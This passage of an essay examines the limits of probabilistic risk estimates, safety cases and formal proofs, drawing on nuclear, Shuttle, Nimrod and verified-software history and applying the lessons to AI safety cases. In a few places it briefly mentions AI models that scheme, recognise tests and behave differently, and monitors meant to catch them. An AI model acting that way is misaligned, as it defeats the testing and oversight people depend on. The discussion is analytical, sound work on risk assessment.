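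The study covered only American water-cooled reactors, so a defender can exclude Chernobyl, which had a very different design. The American record is one melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and at the predicted rate there was a 22% chance of a melt in that time. A critic can reply that the Fukushima reactors followed an American design and that a flood disabled their backup power, a common cause failure from the kind of outside event that the study had judged nearly negligible. Including earlier accidents at smaller plants, such as the partial melt at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the count further. Plants have also changed since 1975, partly because of the accidents, so the record mixes several different rates.

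Most of these counts lie within a factor of 5 of the prediction, which is better than the study's reputation suggests. But they are too few to confirm its error bounds, and two of the accidents happened at plants the study didn't cover.

The nuclear industry contested the Lewis report early on. A paper titled *WASH-1400* (1981) describes how the Electric Power Research Institute, the power companies' research body, compared the study's results with operating experience and concluded that the error bounds, although perhaps understated, were not necessarily "greatly understated". A contractor's report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's results were at most 4 times too low and most likely 12 times too high. Yet it also calculated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supports the committee's main point. If the estimate of 12 applied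 to core melts, the true rate would have been 1 in 240,000, and there would have been only a 2% chance of the American record of one melt.

Other critics thought the later plant studies still left out too much. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that analysts assumed ageing did no damage, reactor vessels could not fail and workers made far fewer mistakes than they did in practice. Yet the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts had been forced to shut down because its reactor vessel had become brittle. Assuming that a failure cannot happen gives it a probability of zero, and a study's error bars do not reflect the chance that the assumption is wrong.

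### Asking panels of experts

The regulator's next major study, NUREG-1150, reassessed the risk at five American plants. A first draft in 1987 drew criticism for how it used expert judgement, so the analysts set up a more formal procedure. In June 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a special committee to review the revised draft, and published the final version in 1990.

The procedure was an expert elicitation, a set method for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities. The analysts chose questions that affected the result and that they could not answer from data, such as how much pressure a melting core would put on the containment building. They recruited panels from different kinds of organisation and trained them in stating probabilities. The experts studied the evidence, discussed how to break each question into parts, and then gave and explained their probability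 distributions in separate interviews. The analysts averaged the answers with equal weights. They then ran the plant model many times on a computer, using values drawn from the combined distributions, so that the final figures would reflect the experts' uncertainty.

For the Surry plant in Virginia, which Rasmussen's team had also analysed, the average estimate of the probability of core damage from faults inside the plant was about 1 in 25,000 per year, with a 90% range from about 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 8,000. The analysts published separate earthquake results from two rival models of the hazard because seismologists disagreed about which was better.

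This made it easier to learn what the analysts believed, because readers could find out who had been asked, what they had been asked and how far they disagreed. But the final distribution still wasn't any one person's belief. An expert on containment pressure had given a view only on that question and might have thought the overall figure too high or too low. The ranges also covered only uncertainty about the sequences in the model, so they didn't reflect the risk from sequences that nobody had included.

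### The Space Shuttle

NASA's early figures for the Space Shuttle came from a much less orderly process. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

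He found similar disagreement about the main engines alone.

| Source of the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Feynman, for faults not yet discovered | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

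Feynman derived his own figure from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one surprise in 500 engine flights. He would not put the risk to a mission below that, even before adding the risk from known faults that engineers had not fixed.

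To estimate the reliability of the solid-fuel boosters, a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. With a crew on board, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

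Feynman's question distinguishes what NASA believed about the Shuttle's safety from what it required. The agency needed the Shuttle to be safe enough for people, and its officials appear to have based their estimate of the risk on that need. They may also have come to believe the estimate. NASA put a schoolteacher on Challenger, which makes more sense if managers believed the danger was tiny. Feynman left open whether NASA exaggerated the Shuttle's safety for internal or external consumption.

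NASA also had a mathematical model of the fault that destroyed Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the boosters. Analysts fitted a curve to data on a similar material and used it to predict how deep the erosion would go. The measurements ranged from half to twice the values on the curve, and nobody understood why some joints eroded more than others. Feynman objected to trusting the result: "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" Officials had taken a result that was conditional on the model as their own view of the danger. They also claimed a safety factor of three because the rings had eroded to only a third of the depth at which one failed in an experiment, although the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all.

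NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger on the 25th and Columbia on the 113th, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

In 2011 NASA analysts applied the risk model they had built up over 30 years to the Shuttle as it had been on its early flights. They put the risk on flights up to and including Challenger at roughly 1 in 10, and the risk at the end of the programme at about 1 in 90. The risk fell mainly after the two disasters, when NASA knew what to fix, rather than steadily with practice.

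By this estimate, even the worried engineers had been too optimistic by a factor of ten. The retrospective figure was calculated with knowledge of which parts had failed. At a rate of 1 in 10, there was also only an 8% chance of the 24 safe flights before Challenger, so either NASA was lucky or the figure is somewhat high. But an error of this size would be expected from people who counted only the dangers they knew about, and the engineers' figures were at least plausible given the flight record.

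### The Nimrod safety case

The British air force's Nimrod XV230, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot duct. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it the year before.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. Its summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, describes the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and had not properly assessed the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. In Haddon-Cave's view, this happened because the people involved assumed the Nimrod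 was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, so they treated writing the case as paperwork.

The Nimrod safety case did match its authors' belief that the aircraft was safe, but they had held that belief before they began, and the analysis did nothing to test it. A reader who took the case as independent evidence would have counted the 30 years of flying twice, once as the known record and once as the basis for the document's conclusion. METR also relied on outside evidence when it agreed with Anthropic about automated research, but it disclosed this, whereas readers of the Nimrod case had no such warning.

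Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases invite this failure. She examined them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), after advising the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and later summarised the objections on an engineers' mailing list (Leveson, 2014). People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Reviewers who follow the argument are prone to the same bias, and regulators can't be experts in every kind of argument a company might choose. Leveson prefers rules based on past accidents, as in civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records of any industry.

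Leveson recounts that a European regulator told her he depended on probabilistic risk assessments because the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand. She asked how he could know that the results were even reasonable if he did not understand the designs, and he had no answer.

Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British safety regime for offshore oil, replies that confirmation bias is why Britain and Australia insist on a regulator who challenges the case. He considers the Nimrod safety case a badly flawed example and finds no support for Leveson's claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases. He also cites a review for the British regulator that found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification of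 hazards. For some companies, preparing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. He agrees with Leveson that rigorous studies are scarce, since major accidents are rare and many other things affect them.

Ladkin (2014), a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, asked on the same mailing list why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias too. People who check compliance with a rule can also see what they expect to see. But a rule such as "no cracks in this part" leaves less room for the bias than letting people choose their own safety argument, and someone who expects to find no cracks may still notice one.

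The defenders' best evidence is the changes they have made. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, reject some of the objections but call confirmation bias a credible one. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) proposes that engineers stop after each level of the argument and look for reasons why its claims might be false before going further. An independent reviewer then examines the result. Hawkins illustrates the method on an infusion pump but does not test whether it reduces bias. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports that research has shown that a case free of the bias is extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

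The Ministry of Defence also kept safety cases. It created the Military Aviation Authority to provide independent oversight, according to its equipment organisation, DE&S. This response fits Wilkinson's diagnosis better than Leveson's, though it doesn't prove him right.

### What engineers kept

Nuclear engineers kept probabilistic risk assessment but changed what they used it for. The commission's instructions of January 1979 already allowed staff to use the study's figures to compare designs and accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. By the late 1990s the American regulator called a decision "risk-based" if it was made on the calculated number alone, and "risk-informed" if staff also considered safety margins, engineering judgement and several independent layers of protection. Those layers are required whatever the calculated number is.

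Comparisons are more reliable than totals because many errors affect both sides equally. If an analyst's failure rates for all pumps are three times too low, the ranking of two designs that depend equally on pumps probably won't change. Ranking also shows engineers what to fix, even if they don't believe the total. Rasmussen's team found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the plants concerned had dealt with it.

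A bad model can still produce a bad ranking. In the two-pump example, an analyst who has overlooked the shared power supply will calculate that a third pump makes the cooling 100 times as reliable. With the shared supply included, the third pump reduces failures by only about 9%, and spending the money on a second supply would do much more good.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the method needs adequate data, good computing tools, a deep understanding of the system's engineering and a sound procedure for limiting the list of scenarios. AI developers have the computing tools, and they have data on some parts of their safeguards from trials such as RobotCorp's with planted code. An event tree could be useful now for those parts. RobotCorp could use one to find out whether a better monitor or a second human reviewer would reduce its risk more.

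The other conditions are mostly missing for AI. A nuclear plant contains thousands of pumps and valves of types that engineers have used for decades, and engineers can usually trace why they fail. AI developers replace their models within months, and an old model's failure rate may not apply to the new one. Developers can't break a model into components with known functions and failure rates, so they can't build a fault tree for the model itself. Unlike a pump, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

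The list of scenarios is also harder to limit for AI. Rasmussen's team could ignore a vast number of faults because a large release of radioactivity is possible only if the fuel melts. No similar physical fact limits how an AI model could do harm. Anthropic's eight pathways are only the ones its staff thought of, and they did not cover the attacks on strangers' software.

Under risk-informed regulation, a nuclear regulator can treat a doubtful number as one consideration among several because it also has design rules, required margins and inspections that decades of accidents have shaped. AI has few settled engineering rules of this kind. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, distinguishes calculated risks from adjectives such as "small", and AI developers mostly publish adjectives. Decisions about AI therefore have to rely on a rating of "low" much more than the nuclear industry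 could ever justifiably have relied on WASH-1400's figure.

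## How much does the chance of a wrong model change the number?

Harold Lewis's committee could not tell whether WASH-1400's probabilities were too high or too low, so it had no better figure to offer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for correcting such figures. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and were concerned with disasters that are very unlikely but could kill a billion people or more. Let X be the event that harm occurs and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then

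P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety case gives only the model-conditional probability, P(X | A), which is the probability of harm if the argument is sound. The all-things-considered probability, P(X), also depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely harm is if it is.

Suppose a safety case puts the probability of harm at 1 in a million. Its author grants a 2% chance that the argument is flawed, and thinks that harm would then have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The total is

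0.000001 × 0.98 + 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 0.000021,

or 21 in a million. The second term contributes 20 of the 21. The worst-case formula of Bloomfield and colleagues is the same sum with harm certain if the argument fails.

### When the stated figure stops mattering

| Stated probability of harm | Chance of a flaw | Probability of harm if flawed | Total, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 21 |
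| 1 in a billion | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 118 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 1 in 10 | 2,001 |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 1 in a million | 1 |

The total cannot fall below the chance of a flaw in the model multiplied by the probability of harm if the model is flawed. This floor is 20 in a million in the first three rows. When the stated figure is far below the floor, it has almost no effect on the total. If the developer improved the system enough to cut the stated figure by a factor of 1,000, the total would fall only from 21 to 20 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw, perhaps by paying for an independent check, would lower it to 11 in a million.

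Physicists have given probabilities much further below the floor than this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper concludes that such a low number lacks robustness. Someone who gave the analysis a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and disaster a one in a billion chance if it was, would put the probability of disaster at 10⁻¹⁸, which is 22 orders of magnitude higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

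The correction matters much less for people who think the risk is large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". If someone calculates a 5% risk and thinks there is a 2% chance that their reasoning is flawed, their corrected estimate will be between 4.9% and 6.9%, however likely they think disaster is if the reasoning is flawed.

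Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could as easily mean that the true risk is lower than stated as that it is higher. They argue that this doesn't hold for tiny probabilities, which can be too low by much more than they can be too high.

### How often are scientific arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues start with retractions to estimate the chance of a flaw. About 0.6 in 10,000 papers in MEDLINE, a medical database, had been retracted, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 10 and 100 in 10,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) gives more recent estimates of the raw rate, ranging from 2 to 8 in 10,000. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so these rates are closer to a minimum for the share of papers with flaws.

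Their other evidence concerns slips in calculation. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in about 88% of them.

AI papers are closer to the subject. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36%, depending on the venue. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and found that 83% were real. The checker caught only 60% of the mistakes they planted as a test, so it probably missed many others. But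 "substantive" covered anything that might change some results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a reader, so most of these papers may still have reached the right conclusion.

The flaw rate therefore ranges from less than 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100%, depending on what counts as a flaw. The formula works with any definition as long as the author uses the same one for both the chance of a flaw and the probability of harm if there is one. Someone who counts minor mistakes should raise the first and lower the second, because most minor mistakes do no damage. A 30% chance of a flaw with a 1 in 15,000 chance of harm gives the same 20 in a million as before. Combining the 30% with the original 1 in 1,000 chance of harm would overstate the risk by a factor of 15.

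None of these studies examined safety cases for AI. Such cases have few reviewers and little settled theory, and the developer usually wants a particular answer, so their flaw rate could well be higher than that of ordinary papers. Anthropic has published only a handful of risk arguments, and its February 2026 rating for biological weapons relied on filters that turned out to be partly switched off. One failure among so few can't establish a rate, but it suggests that 2% may be too low.

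### What happens if the argument is wrong?

Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse during the months when the filters were off. Ord and colleagues describe another flawed safety argument that led to no harm. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up, physicists considered whether it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the probability below 1 in 500 million per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall.

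Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence that high-energy collisions are safe, but nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound, so the conclusion held despite the flaw.

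Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely disaster is if a safety argument fails. For the Large Hadron Collider, they therefore worked backwards from an acceptable loss. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster has to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

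That seems too cautious, since most flaws in a physics paper don't make black holes any more dangerous. As they acknowledge, the black-hole analysis also had backup arguments, each covering the case where the one before it fails. The first argument was that such black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they lost their electric charge quickly, which is unlikely. Even if they did lose it quickly, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars limits how fast they could consume the Earth.

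An AI developer can do something similar by arguing that its model is not scheming and then that monitors would catch it if it were. The second argument lowers the probability of harm if the first fails, provided that it doesn't depend on the same assumptions. The developer can also estimate that probability from operating experience, because doing so requires no theory of how the system works. After 1,000 harmless deployments, the uniform prior gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance that a similar future deployment will cause harm, even for someone who has rejected the safety case.

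### Parameters, models and missing scenarios

American nuclear regulators distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that can make an analysis wrong. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) defines them for probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of nuclear plants, but all three also occur in RobotCorp's safety case.

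Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values that go into the model. If RobotCorp's engineers plant 300 pieces of dangerous code and the checks miss three, the best estimate of the miss rate is 1%, but the result is compatible with anything from about 0.2% to 3%. More trials would narrow the range. Analysts represent this uncertainty with probability distributions and carry them through the calculation, so the published figure can already include it.

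Model uncertainty arises when there are several ways to represent part of the system and none is clearly right. RobotCorp could assume that its agent behaves the same in tests as in real work, or that it behaves better when it suspects a test. More trials of the same kind won't settle which is true. An analyst could weight each model and average the results, but Drouin and colleagues call this "not typical", with NUREG-1150 among the exceptions. Analysts usually choose one model and check whether a credible alternative would change the decision.

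Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. RobotCorp may know that someone could steal the agent and use it elsewhere but exclude theft from the case, and it can still calculate a cautious upper limit for the risk. Other omissions are unknown, as the attacks on strangers' software were when Anthropic drew up its eight pathways and claimed its threat modelling was sufficient. Drouin and colleagues state that no analysis can address failure modes that nobody knows about. Nuclear regulators guard against those with the margins and layers of protection they require anyway, and by monitoring the plant in use.

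Reviewers may also find omissions especially hard to spot. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. Together, the models and tools caught 93 of the errors. Litvak had created the other seven by deleting information.

In the formula, parameter uncertainty belongs mostly inside P(X | A), while a wrong model, an unknown omission or a plain mistake makes the argument unsound. Ord and colleagues complain that the usual division into parameter and model uncertainty overlooks plain mistakes, and they prefer to ask separately whether the background theory, the model and the calculations are adequate. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. The 1954 Castle Bravo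 nuclear test had an inadequate model. Its designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Even a formal proof that harm is impossible makes only P(X | A) zero, and only if its assumptions hold.

### One number, a range or a list of assumptions

Bayesians would combine all of these doubts into one number. They can argue that a developer has to decide somehow, and that not releasing a model is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes a similar case for using rough expert probabilities when nothing better exists. Uncertainty about the chance of a flaw needn't lead to an endless series of further estimates either, because an author who thinks 1% and 3% equally likely can use the average, 2%.

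Ord and colleagues even apply the method to their own paper. In one of their examples, a report gives a probability of 1 in a billion and they revise it to about 1 in a million. A reader who is 90% sure that they are wrong, and that the report's figure should stand, still arrives at

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

or 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the report's figure.

A risk estimate that includes the chance of a wrong model is a belief if its author would act on it. But in the example of 21 in a million, 20 come from two guesses that no model supports, the chance of a flaw and the probability of harm if there is one. A more trusting assessor might guess 0.2% and 1 in 10,000, for a total of 1.2 in a million. A warier one might guess 10% and 1 in 100, for a total of about 1,001 in a million. Both accept the same safety case, with its estimate of 1 in a million, so almost all of the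 difference between their totals comes from the guesses.

Defenders of imprecise probability think such evidence doesn't justify a single number. They represent a person's belief as a set of probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The entry borrows an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next item is toothpaste seems arbitrary. An exact probability that an AI safety case has a fatal flaw may be similarly arbitrary.

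A range from 1.2 to 1,001 in a million is enough for some decisions. If the limit is 1 in 100, every member of the committee accepts the system. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the members disagree, so the range isn't enough to decide. A range from 0 to 100% is worse, because evidence can't narrow it. If an assessor gives that range for the chance that a model is scheming, any ordinary test result leaves it unchanged, because members at 0 and 100% stay where they are. By contrast, a test result ten times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one would change a range of 1% to 50% into one of 0.1% to 9%.

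Elga argued that imprecise beliefs also permit foolish choices. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and a second bet wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees $5, yet someone with no idea of the bias could refuse each in turn. Critics replied that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a range can still be a good description of what someone believes even if the decision rule used with it is bad. The range can therefore be a belief, though not one with a single fair betting price. A developer should publish it only if it reflects real indecision. An executive who privately thinks the risk is 500 in a million but publishes the whole range is withholding a belief.

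Practitioners more often publish the conditional figure with a list of its assumptions. The online essay *in defence of epistemic modesty* supports a similar practice for individual opinions. It distinguishes the probability a person reaches on their own ("by my lights") from the one they hold after considering other people's views. It considers the first more useful to report because others can combine such figures without counting the same opinions twice. Similarly, a reader who doubts one of a safety analyst's assumptions knows where to adjust the conditional figure.

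"1 in a million if these assumptions hold" can also express a belief, though a limited one. It corresponds to a bet that both sides call off if an assumption proves false. An analyst might gladly offer that bet and still refuse to insure the system at close to those odds. The list of assumptions also can't include any that nobody noticed making. The analyst can partly make up for this by publishing the 2% chance of a flaw next to the conditional figure, so that readers can supply their own estimate of the harm if the argument is wrong.

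## What does a formal proof of safety leave to judgement?

For some programs, engineers can prove that a certain kind of failure never happens, rather than only estimate its rate. Like an estimate, the proof rests on assumptions, so it gives a model-conditional failure probability of zero. How much confidence it justifies depends on what it assumes and how often such assumptions have turned out to be wrong.

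In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical model of what the system does with every possible input. They then write a specification, a precise statement of what the system should do. Finally, they prove that the model satisfies the specification, and a computer checks every step of the proof.

Suppose RobotCorp puts a small program between the AI agent's code and the robots' motors. The program receives a requested force in newtons, lowers it to 150 if it is higher, and passes it on. The specification is that the force passed on is never above 150. The proof has two cases. If the request is above 150, the program passes on 150. If the request is 150 or less, the program passes it on unchanged. Both results meet the specification, and every number falls under one of the two cases, so the proof covers even requests that no tester would think of. By contrast, 3,000 successful tests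 would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000.

The proof is correct, but a robot with this program could still hurt someone. The agent's code might request −500 newtons, a pull of 500, and the program would pass it on because −500 is less than 150. This is a specification gap, the difference between the property that was proved and the safety people wanted. RobotCorp could close this gap by limiting the force in both directions, but even 150 newtons is too much if the robot is holding a blade.

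A safety proof can fail because its model of the world is wrong, as when a worn motor delivers twice the requested force. It can also fail because a bug in the proof checker lets a false proof through. Engineers can check for these errors by measuring the motor and feeding the checker false statements. To find a specification gap, someone has to think about what people want and notice that the formal statement doesn't capture it.

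Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that any program satisfies it.

### The record of verified software

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. Its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. They list the assumptions behind the proof in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors have to be correct, as do about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware has to work as modelled, and no other device may overwrite the kernel's memory.

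The developers' proof that secrets don't leak assumes that their formal model includes every channel through which information could escape. They know this assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret from how long a computation takes. The proof is still valid for the channels in the model, but someone who read only its conclusion would wrongly believe that it also rules out leaks through timing.

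The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and their proof checker is correct, but they consider these assumptions much less likely to cause trouble than the others. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, reports that they still test the kernel's speed, the configurations that no proof covers, and whether the functions the kernel offers to other programs are the ones people intended, which is a check for a specification gap.

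Outsiders have tested other verified programs. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs. They ran each program through several compilers, which translate C into processor instructions, and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers.

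They also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved most of the translation correct, and found eight bugs that made it produce wrong code. Six were in a part that the proof did not cover. One of these made the compiled program treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. The other two came from an incomplete model of the processor, which did not limit a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would catch oversized numbers, and it did.

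Yang and colleagues found a total of 124 bugs in the middle stages of GCC and LLVM, where compilers optimise the code, but none in CompCert's. They put most of their effort into GCC and LLVM, but they also used about six years of processor time to test CompCert. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong-code errors. Regehr, one of the testers, later said that people could gain more confidence in CompCert by checking that its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right, and by continuing to compare its output with that of other compilers.

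*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found during more than eight months of searching three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system lets several computers keep consistent copies of the same data, and each came with a machine-checked proof.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
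| Code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and the language's libraries | 11 | The server deleted its old backup before it had saved the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check repeated a condition that the program had just established, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed, even if it was wrong |
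| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The check that could never fail is a real example of Ladkin's empty specification. Another bug, one of the 11, crashed a function that the system had generated from verified code. The function listed the requests that a server had missed. The proof did not cover memory use, and the function ran out of memory when the server was more than 500,000 requests behind.

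IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once, although the server did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the standard they were proving, as they understood it, did not require the protection. Specialists therefore disagreed about what the proof should have covered, even though the standard was a technical term with a textbook definition.

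The study covered only three prototypes, but each had at least four bugs. A developer who assumes a whole system is free of faults because its core is verified is therefore probably wrong. The proofs worked where they applied. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, Fonseca and colleagues found 12 errors in the corresponding protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. They also explain that verified parts seldom fail because a failure requires two mistakes, one by the programmer and another in the specification or the tool that hides the first.

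### Does a proof apply to a machine?

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that verifying a program by proof, as a completely reliable way to guarantee its performance, "is not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience.

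In *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter to the journal, ten computer scientists called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that anyone in the field aimed at an absolute guarantee. One of them was Nancy Leveson, later a critic of safety cases. Fetzer replied that the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had aimed at such a guarantee. Hoare had written that people could, in principle, use "purely deductive reasoning" to find out all the consequences of running a program.

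The logician Jon Barwise quoted the same sentence when summing up the debate in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989). A reader then pointed out that Barwise had dropped some words from the middle, where Hoare referred to the consequences of running a program "in any given environment". Without those words, a claim that depended on the environment became absolute. A summary of a safety case can also leave out the conditions on which its claims depend.

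Barwise thought that Fetzer was right about the limits of proof but wrong to be so pessimistic. All proofs in applied mathematics are about models, and engineers rely on them when they have good evidence that the model fits. Models of computers fit unusually well because people designed the computers. Paulson similarly thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing.

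But Barwise also distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of the whole system, which includes its users and surroundings. A proof that a program carries out an algorithm is of little use if the job needed a different algorithm. To prove that the whole system works, engineers would also need a model of what users believe, want and do. Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. A safety case for an AI model is about the whole system in this sense. The gap between a formal description of society and society itself is much larger than the small gap Fetzer identified between a logic circuit and its mathematical description.

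### Proofs too long to read

In 1979 the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis objected that mathematicians trust a proof because other mathematicians have read it, and that nobody would read the long, boring proofs that real programs need. In November 2026 computer checks confirmed a famous result whose proof was far too long for anyone to read.

The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The two communities, which maintain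 Lean and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version that followed on November 25.

Computer checks could settle the matter within a day because mathematicians already agreed on what the proof had to establish. The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at inputs whose real part is ½. Stating this in Lean takes a few lines, plus definitions that many people have checked. People can therefore know what the proof establishes without understanding its 17 million lines.

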